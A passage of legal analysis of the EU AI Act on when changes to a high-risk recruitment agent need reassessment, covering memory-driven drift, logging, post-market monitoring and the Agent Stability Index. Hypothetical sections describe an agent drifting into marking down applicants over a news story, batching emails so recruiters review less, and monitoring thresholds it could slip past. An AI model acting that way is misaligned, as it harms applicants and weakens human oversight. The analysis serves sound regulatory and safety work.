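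On the wording of Article 3(23), a change that the provider foresaw is not a substantial modification, even if the system doesn't learn. If so, the special exemption for learning systems, which has stricter conditions, seems to add very little. One could therefore argue that legislators wanted a detailed plan from every provider that relies on having foreseen a change. Schnurr treats the general rule on foreseen changes and the exemption for learning systems as separate ways to avoid reassessment, which seems the more natural reading. A cautious provider would describe every planned change in the detail that point 2(f) requires, since that point isn't limited to learning systems.

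### Seven changes to the recruitment agent

Schnurr's main example is close to the supermarket case. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs, and its HR department or the vendor then changes it in several ways. Adding a new tool to those changes gives seven cases, for which these are the likely results:

| Change | Substantial modification? | What the result depends on |
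| --- | --- | --- |
| Use for internal promotions | Yes, unless already assessed | Promotion is a separate use in Annex III |
| Video analysis of candidates | Almost certainly, if unplanned | New kind of data, new function |
| All job roles instead of entry-level ones | Disputed | How narrowly the provider defined the purpose |
| New scoring weights in the vendor's interface | Probably not, within tested settings | Which settings the provider tested |
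| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Disputed | Whether the provider planned it and set limits |
| New underlying language model | Disputed | Planning, and the meaning of "affected" |
| New tool | Depends on the tool | Whether existing controls still work |

In Schnurr's main case, the HR department uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that recommends candidates based on video recordings. Schnurr concludes that these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

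The move to promotions would probably require a new assessment by itself, because Schnurr thinks a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial. Video analysis leaves the purpose unchanged, but the firm's 2,000 mock vacancies contained no video, so it has no evidence that the feature treats people with a strong accent, a facial scar or a cheap webcam fairly. If the feature inferred candidates' emotions, the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would probably apply, and a conformity assessment could not make it lawful.

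In one variant, the retailer uses the system for every job it advertises, without adding data or functions. This is still recruitment, so it stays under the same point of Annex III. However, the Act defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, and a competency profile for shelf stackers is little help in choosing an accountant. Schnurr regards such extensions within one listed use as ambiguous and wants guidance on them. Ferrario and Hatherley give a change of target population as an example of a changed purpose. Their examples are mostly clinical, but by analogy the retailer would need a new assessment.

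**Scoring weights.** In another variant, the HR department uses the vendor's interface to give some criteria more weight and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. For example, if the department gives the highest weight to uninterrupted employment, the ranking will disadvantage parents who took time off to raise children.

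The vendor can hardly say that it did not foresee customers using its own settings, but it may have foreseen that they would move a slider without testing the extreme values itself. The simplest solution is for the interface to offer only the range of weights that the vendor has tested. An agent's standing instructions are harder to limit. If a recruiter can add instructions in free text, such as "prefer people who live nearby", the vendor cannot test every possible instruction.

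**Retraining.** Suppose the ranking tool contains its own scoring model, which the HR department periodically retrains on the last 12 months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but Schnurr notes that performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. It is uncertain whether this counts as "learning" under Article 43(4). Schnurr's example of the exemption is online learning from user interactions or the operating environment. Ferrario and Hatherley also include periodic retraining, if the provider has defined the permitted updates and expected performance shifts in advance.

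A plan could fix the 12-month window, keep the model's inputs the same, and require each new version to pass the test on pairs of identical CVs under different names before release. It would also have to address feedback, because if last year's applications are labelled with the agent's own rankings, the new model will partly learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. Article 15 requires providers of learning systems to reduce this risk. Retraining under such a plan is probably exempt from a new assessment. Otherwise, the need for one depends on whether the shift between groups is large enough to affect compliance.

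**A new language model.** In Schnurr's last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the change significantly affects the system's predictive accuracy. Such a change is more serious for an agent than for a scoring program because the model also decides which tools to call. The new model might read CVs better but skip unreadable scans more often.

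The firm could foresee the replacement in its first assessment by stating that it will install successor models, repeat all 10,000 test runs each time, and release a new version only if it stays within the limits. The objection is that the firm can't foresee how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) calls the idea that providers could anticipate all permissible changes "practically untenable", particularly for generative AI. The firm might answer that its plan fixes the test in advance and leaves the result open. If an authority rejected that answer, every replacement that affects compliance would need a new assessment.

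Schnurr counts extra tools among the system-level changes that can alter the risk, along with new data sources and revised instructions to the model. Adding a thirteenth tool would raise the number of possible sequences of up to eight calls from 469,070,940 to 883,708,280, and 47% of the new total would include that tool. But we can't tell much about compliance from the size of the increase, because a tool that converts time zones would produce the same increase and probably nobody would demand a new assessment for it.

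Adding a tool that sends text messages would clearly affect compliance with Article 14, even if every part of the assessed system still worked as before. The agent's outgoing e-mail waits in a queue for a recruiter, but text messages would bypass that queue, so the agent could reject an applicant by text before any recruiter had seen the message. If the firm had documented and enforced a rule that no message of any kind reaches an applicant until a recruiter releases it, it could have added the tool within the limits of its first assessment.

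### Comparison with the Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The meaning of "affected" matters most when a change alters performance without breaching any limit. Suppose the firm allows its agent to lose at most 10 in every 10,000 applicants. In tests, the old model lost four per 10,000 and the new one lost eight. The agent still meets the firm's limit, but the risk to applicants has doubled.

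Recital 128 bases the AI Act's concept of substantial modification on the one already common in EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, a change is a substantial modification when three conditions all hold: the change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the change creates a different kind of hazard or makes the product riskier; and someone makes the product available or, where the law covers this, puts it into service. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes a similar definition legally binding for machines.

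If the firm had not planned the new model, the Blue Guide's three conditions suggest that it needs a new assessment, because the level of risk has increased. But under Schnurr's rule of thumb for applying the Blue Guide, the change must also require new protective measures, and a doubling that stays within the limit arguably requires none. If the new model lost two applicants instead of eight, the Blue Guide would suggest that no new assessment is needed, provided the model created no new hazard. The AI Act's wording is less helpful, since an improvement also "affects" compliance in the ordinary sense of the word. It would be odd to make the firm reassess an agent because it had become safer, so the Blue Guide's focus on new or increased risk seems a sensible way to read the Act, although the guide is not binding.

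It also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. This is of limited help to the firm, which still needs to know when an update affects compliance.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, defines "substantial modification" much as Article 3(23) does, and the Commission has drafted guidance on applying that definition to software. According to Schnurr, the draft guidance treats an update as a substantial modification if it introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The factors it lists include whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or severity of a known risk.

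These factors work fairly well for an agent's tools. If the firm lets the agent open portfolio links in CVs for the first time, attackers gain a new place to hide instructions. If the firm patches a flaw in the file converter, it removes a risk and adds none. But an update can make the rankings less fair without helping any attacker, and cybersecurity factors would not show this. Schnurr therefore recommends the guidance's method but not its thresholds.

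The final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, it clarifies substantial modification, among other topics, and includes 67 practical examples. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), expects authorities and notified bodies to look to it to interpret the Act consistently. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance burdens.

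Providers of high-risk AI do not yet have an equivalent. *Article 96* of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission lists them among its planned guidance in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues during 2026. By early December, the Commission had apparently not published even a draft of the guidelines on substantial modification. The Omnibus set no deadline for them, though it set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws.

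Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should include criteria for judging when a change affects compliance, a typology of changes, and lists of examples that do and do not count as substantial. The lists could draw on existing guidance for medical software. Of the three, the lists would probably help the firm most, because its engineers have to decide about updates far more often than its lawyers do.

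### The advantage of a broad first assessment

Several of the disputed results depend on what the provider foresaw, which the provider itself records in its assessment. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines in advance how the burden of reassessment will fall on the companies involved. A firm that assesses its agent for entry-level shop jobs with one named model may have to reassess it often, while one that assesses it for recruitment in general, with successive models and any messaging tool, may hardly ever have to.

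A broad assessment should take more work. To cover all job roles, the firm would need mock vacancies for accountants and lorry drivers as well as shelf stackers, and would have to show that the agent handles them acceptably. But the recruitment agent goes through internal control, so no outsider checks whether the testing is as broad as the firm's claim unless an authority investigates. Ferrario warns that vague rules may encourage companies to exploit the ambiguity to avoid reassessment.

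How much this matters depends on how strictly authorities read "foreseen or planned". A provider could write that it "may update the agent from time to time", which would cover every possible update without providing evidence about any of them. If that were enough, any firm could avoid Article 43(4) by including such a sentence. Schnurr says that changes to learning systems must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and the same condition seems reasonable for other planned changes. A broad assessment would then be useful only to the extent that the firm had set limits and tested them.

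Small changes can accumulate even under strict limits. Suppose the firm retrains the ranking tool every quarter. It releases each new version if the gap between identical CVs under different names has grown by no more than half a percentage point since the previous version. If the gap grows by 0.3 points each time, every version passes, but after two years the gap has grown by 2.4 points.

To address this problem, Schnurr proposes that the AI Office could require periodic checks of whether a series of updates, each too small to be a substantial modification, adds up to one. Schnurr also recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the regime so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in that recommendation.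 The periodic checks would run somewhat against that interest, and Schnurr notes that their benefits have to be weighed against the extra compliance burden.

The Act may already require part of this. Article 3(23) refers to what the provider foresaw in the *initial* conformity assessment, which suggests the firm should compare each version with the one it originally assessed, not with last quarter's. On that reading, the retraining in the example would exceed the half-point limit at the second update. A periodic check would still be useful because it would set a deadline for making the comparison.

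### When a changed system is legally a new one

Ferrario argues that the Act contains an implicit answer to the philosophical question of when a thing that changes over time stops being the same thing. The classic example is the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. Under the Act, the conformity assessment sets a baseline, post-market monitoring checks whether the system still matches it, and a substantial modification makes it legally a new system.

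Ferrario's example of the problem is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The hospital's engineers modify it too. Its accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians consider it a different one that needs a full reassessment.

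Ferrario adapts a theory of artefacts to settle such disputes. An AI system remains the same if it keeps its basic function, the requirements for how it should work (its "trustworthiness profile"), and the level at which it meets them. In the hospital case, the fairness constraints and new explanations change the profile, so the system is new unless the provider had determined those changes in advance and the system's trustworthiness level did not fall.

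Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a small number of levels, so that a drop to a lower level leads to reassessment but minor fluctuations within a level do not. Ferrario and Hatherley give a toy example that uses only accuracy, with a boundary at 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.89 leads to reassessment, but a fall to 0.91 does not. Under this approach, the recruitment firm would not have to reassess its system because of the new model, since a rise from four lost applicants to eight would stay within the same level.

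But Ferrario's combined score would allow a temporary decline in one dimension if the others remained high. The AI Act's essential requirements apply separately, so finding better accountants would not make a recruitment agent compliant if it discriminated more. The provider would also choose the weights, although Ferrario would require it to declare and justify them. The levels would therefore work better as separate minimums for each requirement than as a single score.

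A change that needs no new assessment can still confuse recruiters. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't tell why the same input now produces a different result. For example, a CV that the agent would have ranked third last week might rank twentieth after an update. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers tell users when a permitted change is large enough to affect how much to rely on the system. Telling recruiters about every update would make the important ones harder to notice.

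### Older systems and significant design changes

Recruitment agents on the market before 2 December 2027 lose their exemption under Article 111(2) if they undergo "significant changes in their designs", rather than a substantial modification. Recital 177 treats the two as equivalent in substance, but the tests can give different results.

The older agent never had an initial conformity assessment, so its provider has no document in which it could have foreseen a change. A firm that has assessed its agent may be able to replace the language model under a plan, but a firm that does the same to an exempt agent in 2028 risks bringing the whole system under the Act. The firm with the exempt agent therefore has a reason to keep using an old model even when a better one exists.

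The tests also treat a change of intended purpose differently. If the supermarket chain starts using an older agent for promotions without altering it, only the agent's purpose has changed. Recital 177 refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose", whereas Article 111(2) mentions only design, even after the Omnibus rewrote it. The recitals to the Omnibus do not remove the uncertainty either. The relevant recital first says that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", and then says that a *significant* change ends it.

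Changes made before the deadline don't trigger a conformity assessment. The firm could add video analysis in November 2027, sell one copy, and keep selling that version without an assessment. After the deadline, the firm may still be able to avoid an assessment when the agent gains new tools. If the firm designed the agent from the start to accept any tool that a customer connects, it can argue that connecting one is ordinary use and doesn't change the design. The agent could then gain access to payroll records, social media profiles and a text-messaging service, and the firm could still claim that the design hadn't changed since it was sold in 2027.

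## An agent whose behaviour shifts although nobody updated it

Even if the firm never updates its recruitment agent, the agent may come to act differently over time. This is behavioural drift.

### Six months of notes

Suppose the firm sells its recruitment agent to the supermarket chain in March 2028, this time with a memory. After each run, the language model writes a few notes about what worked, and the surrounding program saves them. At the start of the next run, the program picks the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The technical documentation describes this function, but the firm ran all its tests with the memory empty.

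In April the notes are mostly about calendars, for example that a store manager never interviews before ten. By June the agent sorts applicants by the job titles in the database and opens only the 40 most promising CVs. It used to open every CV before ranking anyone, but it changed because recruiters accepted several shortlists made the new way and the notes recorded the success.

In September the agent looks up an applicant's former employer on the web and finds a news report about thefts at one of the employer's warehouses in 2025. It queries the applicant database for everyone who worked there that year, ranks all six lower, and saves a note to repeat the check.

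The agent has stayed within the firm's permissions, which let it query the database and search for employers, though not for applicants' names. But nobody documented or tested the use of a news story to cast suspicion on a group of applicants.

The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input, are the same as in March, but its input now includes six months of its own notes.

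### Whether the system has changed

Article 3(23) applies only to "a change to an AI system", and the firm can argue that there hasn't been one. The model, program, tools, permissions and standing instructions all match the documentation. On this view the notes are data, like the rows in the applicant database, and adding data doesn't change the system. The Act's definition of an AI system also allows for adaptation after deployment, so an agent that has adapted is arguably still the system the firm assessed.

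The opposite view is that the stored notes are part of the system. If an engineer added the line "check former employers for thefts" to the standing instructions, that would clearly change the system. When the program adds the same line from memory, the model receives the same text and the six applicants drop just as far.

The Act's wording favours this second view. Nobody installs the changes that Article 43(4) exempts in systems that continue to learn, so legislators must have thought that a system could change without an update. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, and a firm hardly needs an automatic log to discover its own updates. (It might need one to discover a customer's, so this second argument is weaker.)

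A shift in behaviour isn't necessarily a modification. Schnurr's proposed criteria use changes in "system behaviour or outputs" to judge whether a modification affects compliance, which presupposes that something in the system has changed. If only the applicants' work histories differ between March and September, the shortlists will differ even though the agent is the same. The firm can test whether the agent's memory caused the shift by running September's vacancies twice, once with the current memory and once with an empty one. If the employer check disappears when the memory is empty, the notes caused it.

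A workable test is whether the program keeps the information after the run. CVs and web pages that the model reads during one run are ordinary inputs, while notes that the program saves and feeds into later runs work more like standing instructions. Most of these notes still wouldn't amount to a substantial modification, because they record things that don't affect compliance, such as a manager's dislike of early interviews.

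### Anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by which an agent's behaviour can change at runtime, each with different legal consequences.

Anticipated adaptive behaviour includes choosing tools from a documented catalogue, using information from earlier in the same session, and retrieving documents to work from. It does not change the weights or architecture. Nannini and colleagues do not count this behaviour as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. The agent's new routine in June only partly meets these conditions, because the firm foresaw that the agent would choose its own order of steps but never tested the agent with a memory that favoured opening 40 CVs.

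An agent learns continuously if it updates its weights from deployment data, fine-tunes itself on its interactions with users, or otherwise shifts its decision boundaries. Nannini and colleagues say this may count as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test it. The recruitment agent does not learn in any of these ways.

Emergent behavioural drift is the hardest case. An agent may find uses for its tools that the provider did not anticipate, build up memory across sessions that changes its behaviour, extend its scope by combining tools, or develop ways around human oversight. The employer check is a fairly clear example of drift. Evasion of oversight could be harder to spot. If the notes recorded that recruiters release queued e-mails faster in batches of 50, the agent might start batching them. The queue would still work as documented, but recruiters would read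 less of what they released.

These categories overlap because they depend partly on what happens in the software and partly on what the provider anticipated. The provider planned the memory but not its contents, so it could call the notes anticipated adaptation, and an authority could call them drift. The law firm Bristows points out that all three mechanisms may look identical from the outside. A recruiter who sees an experienced forklift driver ranked 60th can't tell whether the cause is retraining, a saved note or chance.

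### Whether memory counts as learning

If accumulating notes counts as continuing to learn, the firm can use the exemption in Article 43(4) for changes it determined in advance. The June routine fits the description of learning on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page well, because the agent adapted how it shortlists without anyone telling it to.

On the other hand, the recital refers to changes in "the algorithm and the performance", and a saved sentence is not obviously part of an algorithm. Engineers usually reserve "learning" for changes to a model's weights. Nannini and colleagues also treat memory across sessions as a source of drift, separate from continuous learning.

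The broader reading seems better. Otherwise two agents that adapt to the same feedback in the same way could come under different rules because one stores the result as numbers and the other as sentences.

This reading helps the firm less than it might hope, because the exemption requires a detailed plan. A plan for the agent's memory could allow notes on calendars and on how recruiters like their shortlists laid out, exclude notes about applicants or employers, and require every note to be deleted after 90 days. The firm would also have to test the agent with realistic notes in its memory. The employer check would fall outside such a plan. If memory did not count as learning, the general rule would apply, and the check would not meet that either because the firm didn't foresee it.

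If the memory counted as "learning", Article 15's duty to address feedback loops would also apply. The June routine contains such a loop. Recruiters accepted the shortlists and the agent recorded this as success in its notes, but the recruiters never saw the applicants whose CVs the agent had left unopened.

### A modification without a date or a sale

Nannini and colleagues find a more basic problem in EU product law. In their view, the Blue Guide's test for software changes suits firmware updates and patches, which happen at a particular moment, while drift is continuous. The test also requires that someone has made the product available again, and it is unclear whether anyone has when the same installation starts to behave differently. They call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework" and think Article 3(23) resolves it only partly.

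The lack of a new sale matters much less under the AI Act, because the European Commission's text of Article 43(4) also covers a system that the current customer keeps using. An agent sold once, in March, can therefore need another assessment in September. The July amendments, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, left this rule and the definition of substantial modification unchanged.

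A bigger problem is that the modification didn't happen on any particular day. Suppose the agent matched news reports against work histories in no runs in March, 1% in July, 4% in August and 15% in September. The firm can create a date by setting a limit in advance, say 2%, and reviewing the agent when the share of runs crosses it. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but without one the firm could always say that this week's agent is nearly the same as last week's.

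It is also unclear who made the modification, which matters because a customer who makes one can become the provider. The supermarket's recruiters influenced the notes by accepting shortlists, but it would be strange if ordinary use made the supermarket a provider. Responsibility more plausibly stays with the firm, which designed the memory. If a recruiter had told the agent to distrust everyone from a certain warehouse, the case for treating the supermarket as the provider would be stronger.

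Memory can also make copies of the same product behave differently. Ferrario and Hatherley note that two copies of what appears to be the same system can differ in behaviour between sites, for example because of local data. With 200 customers, the firm would have 200 memories to monitor under a single conformity assessment.

### What the firm needs in order to detect drift

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, the system's automatic logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and possible substantial modifications, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's own monitoring. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the results, so the recruitment firm has to decide what to record.

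A log of tool calls would show that the agent opened a news page and then queried the database, but not which saved note prompted these steps. The model's written reasoning might mention the note, but Bristows warns that such reasoning may not accurately reflect what drove the behaviour.

Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that providers must treat runtime state as "versioned architecture". Providers would save snapshots of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and permission policies at set intervals, and log which notes the program supplied in each run.

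The firm could then load the March and September snapshots and run the same mock vacancies on both. Even two replays of one snapshot will differ somewhat, so the firm has to look for larger differences than that. If the March version carried out the employer check in none of 10,000 runs and the September version did so in 1,400, chance would not plausibly explain the difference. The firm would also need saved copies of the web pages, since the live web will have changed.

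Nannini and colleagues consider the minimum for compliance to be snapshots, continuous monitoring against the assessed baseline, automatic alerts when drift passes a threshold, and a written procedure for deciding whether a detected change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23).

Thresholds work only for things the firm measures. The employer check loses no applicants and might treat identical CVs under different names identically, so the firm's two earlier measures may not change. Counting which tools the agent uses in succession might detect the check, if the agent rarely followed a web page with a database query in March. An unusual pair of tools doesn't prove anything is wrong, but it gives the firm a reason to read those runs.

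Data protection law complicates the record-keeping. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants providers to separate an agent's memory by user and by processing activity, set strict retention periods, and make it possible to erase a person's data. They think these requirements and the AI Act both point to a memory that is bounded, auditable and erasable. The two can still conflict. The firm wants to keep its snapshots for years so that it can replay them, but an applicant may be entitled to have personal data in them deleted. A snapshot may then no longer reproduce what the agent did. Keeping applicants' details out of the notes would avoid most of this conflict.

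According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, post-market monitoring must be active and systematic, and must allow the provider to evaluate continuous compliance. Waiting for complaints isn't enough, and it would work badly here because the six applicants don't know about the news report. Article 72 says deployers may provide data, so the firm would be wise to secure access to the supermarket's logs in the sales contract. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the recruitment agent's obligations begin.

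### The Agent Stability Index

One proposal for measuring drift comes from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, which combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index:

ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

Each letter is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. *C* is the consistency of responses and reasoning. *T* covers which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. *I* is coordination between agents, and *B* covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error and the rate of human intervention. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then uses rolling windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

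Rath applied it to 847 simulated workflows in enterprise automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring. They ranged from 5 to 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127. Using a looser threshold of 0.85, Rath found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows that fell below 0.70 did much worse than stable ones:

| Measure | Stable | Drifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed successfully | 87.3% | 50.6% |
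| Response accuracy | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Completion time | 8.7 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| Human interventions per task | 0.31 | 0.98 |

These numbers all come from simulations, not from observing real agents. Nannini and colleagues call the work an "empirical study" showing that degradation is measurable, but a simulation mostly shows what follows from its own assumptions. In the list of limitations, Rath describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, although the methods section describes only simulations. The simulated agents are modelled on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, which are several generations old. The comparison is also partly circular, because human intervention is both part of the index and one of the outcomes.

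The weights also create a problem for using the index in compliance. If all three tool measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so an agent could use its tools completely differently without setting off the alarm. The recruitment agent also works alone, so the quarter of the index that measures coordination between agents doesn't apply to it. A more basic problem is that the index measures stability, so an agent that discriminated consistently from the first day would score well, and one that stopped losing scanned CVs might appear to drift.

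Some of the separate measures are more useful than the total. To compare the order of tool calls, Rath counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If the agent used to query the database, read CVs and rank them, and now also ranks once before reading, the difference is one insertion. The firm could track this count separately instead of averaging it with the length of the agent's e-mails.

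Rath also argues that tests before sale are too short, and estimates from the simulation that tests of fewer than 50 turns would catch only 25% of eventual drift cases. The percentage deserves little weight, but the reasoning is sound. An agent's outputs become its later inputs, so small habits can reinforce themselves, and a test that starts with an empty memory gives them no time to develop.

### Whether untraceable drift rules out compliance

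Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. In their view, a provider fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and post-market monitoring if it cannot show that the agent stays within the assessed boundaries and cannot detect when the agent leaves them. They presented this in April as the current legal position, although the requirements do not yet apply to a recruitment agent.

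Their argument is strongest on logging and monitoring. If the firm overwrote the memory every night and kept no copies, it could not use its logs to identify a substantial modification that came from the notes. The agent would fail to meet Article 12 even if it never treated an applicant badly.

For oversight and accuracy, the conclusion is too broad. A block on unapproved e-mails works whatever the agent's memory contains, so the firm can demonstrate that part of its oversight without tracing any drift. Article 12 requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the intended purpose, and the firm surely need not explain why the agent now schedules more interviews on Tuesdays. It is more defensible to say that a provider can't show compliance if its agent could drift, without the provider noticing, in ways that affect whether it meets the requirements.

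That standard may still be hard to meet. Nannini and colleagues say that nobody has yet published the methods needed to demonstrate conformity when a system of several agents drifts. Conformity is easier to demonstrate for a single agent, partly because the firm can remove the main cause of drift. It could clear the memory after each run or let the agent save only calendar entries. Recruiters would then have to repeat their preferences, but the firm would have far less to trace, so compliance would be easier than with an unrestricted memory.

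### How far monitoring can repair the first assessment

One option is to accept that an assessment before sale will miss drift and rely on the duties after sale to catch it. The Act partly supports this approach because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to examine before sale how it will monitor the agent afterwards. Bristows suggests monitoring the live agent against the assessment as a fixed baseline, so that the provider can identify, date and measure any later change.

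But this approach needs a good first assessment. If the March documentation only lists the agent's 12 tools, the September agent will still match it, even if it uses those tools differently. The firm needs a baseline that records how the agent used its tools in March, and limits that separate acceptable variation from drift. Monitoring can add to that evidence over time, but the firm has to set the limits first.

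The firm that assessed the agent also monitors it. The firm decides what to measure, which thresholds to set and how often to check, and it has a commercial reason not to discover that its product needs a new assessment. Market surveillance authorities can inspect the logs, but they first need some reason to look at this agent.

If the agent keeps writing notes, a new assessment after drift can go out of date too. The firm would do better to restore an earlier snapshot and block the kind of note that caused the drift. If the agent then behaves as it did in March, the firm arguably no longer has a modified system to reassess, though the Act does not expressly address this.

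Restoring the agent doesn't help the six applicants. With complete logs, the firm can identify everyone the agent marked down and ask the supermarket to reconsider them, but this is too late for an interview if someone else already has the job. If the firm reviews its logs monthly, the supermarket may have filled the job before anyone sees the note about thefts.

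## A general-purpose assistant that begins to rank job applicants

A firm that sells a recruitment agent knows its product is high-risk, but a company that licenses an ordinary office assistant may not expect the rules for high-risk systems to affect it, because the vendor never assessed the assistant as high-risk.

Suppose a hotel group licenses such an assistant in 2028 for all 4,000 of its employees. The assistant is a general-purpose AI system, meaning that it is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. It answers questions, drafts letters and summarises documents. Schnurr describes several ways in which an assistant like this can end up in recruitment. Applied to the hotel group, they give four versions:

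- The group builds a CV-ranking tool on top of the assistant.
- The group's recruiters use the assistant to compare candidates.
- The vendor adds planning and tool use.
- The assistant, now an agent, ranks applicants although nobody asked it to.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's role in three situations:

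- **Point (a):** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The hotel group would do this if it bought an assessed recruitment agent and gave it the group's brand, although the contract can allocate the obligations differently.
- **Point (b):** it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. Adding unplanned video analysis to that recruitment agent would probably qualify.
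- **Point (c):** it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Points (a) and (b) only apply to systems that are already high-risk. For an ordinary office assistant, that leaves point (c).

### The group builds a CV-ranking tool

The group's IT department writes a small program that sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a fixed set of instructions. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that a company in this position becomes the provider under point (c). The group may not have altered the assistant, but it has given it a new purpose that is listed in Annex III.

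The group is now both provider and deployer. Before first using the system, it has the same duties as a specialist recruitment firm has before selling such a system, even if the group's IT department spent only an afternoon on the program.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the legal separation between provider and deployer breaks down in such cases. Its example is a deployer that takes an openly available language model, adds a program that runs it in a loop, and connects it to a live database. It finds no clear framework in the Act for attributing liability for what the combined system does. This seems too pessimistic about the Act's own duties, because a company that builds a system this way and uses it under its own name is a provider by the ordinary definition. The Act mostly leaves compensation for damage to other laws.

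Once the group becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else. Article 25(2) requires the vendor to cooperate closely with the group and supply the necessary information, as well as the technical access and other help that the group can reasonably expect, especially for the conformity assessment. The group would want to know which language model the assistant uses, what the vendor has tested, and how much notice it will get before the vendor replaces the model. Schnurr notes that it remains undetermined how much help the vendor must give, and how this duty fits with trade secrets.

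Under Article 25(2), the vendor does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers may not change its assistant into a high-risk system. The group would then have all the provider's duties but might lack the documents it needs to fulfil them. In practice, customers should treat such an exclusion as a sign that they need a different product for recruitment. Schnurr asks where the exclusion has to appear and whether the vendor must support it with technical safeguards. A clause deep in the terms of service is easy to add, but few people will read it. A filter that detects and blocks batches of CVs is harder to build, but it would also stop customers who never read the terms.

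Article 25(4) might still help the group, because it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It has no exemption for a supplier that has excluded high-risk use, so Schnurr considers it unclear whether paragraph 4 could require the vendor to give the help it avoided under paragraph 2. That would make the exemption in paragraph 2 nearly pointless, so it seems more sensible to apply paragraph 4 only to suppliers that have accepted high-risk use. Even if paragraph 4 applied, a vendor that has banned recruitment would probably end the licence rather than sign an agreement to support that use.

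The vendor may never find out about the tool. Schnurr sees no direct duty on the group to inform the vendor, and a vendor with many customers may be unable to monitor every use. The group must register its tool in the EU database, so the vendor could in theory look for it there.

### Recruiters compare candidates

Suppose instead that the group builds nothing. Its recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for a table comparing skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr thinks it is less clear here whether the use is sufficiently connected to a high-risk purpose to make the group a provider.

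DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, identifies the key test in the Commission's draft guidelines as whether a system "materially influences" a decision about a person. Tools that filter, score or rank candidates typically do. Tools that only put CVs into a common format, detect duplicates or plan interviews may fall outside the high-risk category.

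Whether summarising CVs amounts to filtering candidates depends on how the recruiter uses the summaries. If the recruiter also reads every CV, the summaries mostly save time. But if the recruiter reads 90 summaries and opens only the ten most promising CVs, the assistant has effectively filtered the candidates. The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks might cover some of this work, but it never applies to a system that profiles people, and an assistant that produces a table rating each candidate's strengths is probably profiling them.

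Even if the use is high-risk, it is doubtful whether the group has changed the assistant's intended purpose. DLA Piper says that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. This fits point (c) but not the Act's definition, under which intended purpose means the use intended by the *provider*. A use outside that purpose may be misuse. A recruiter who pastes in five CVs on one occasion has arguably misused the assistant without giving it a new purpose.

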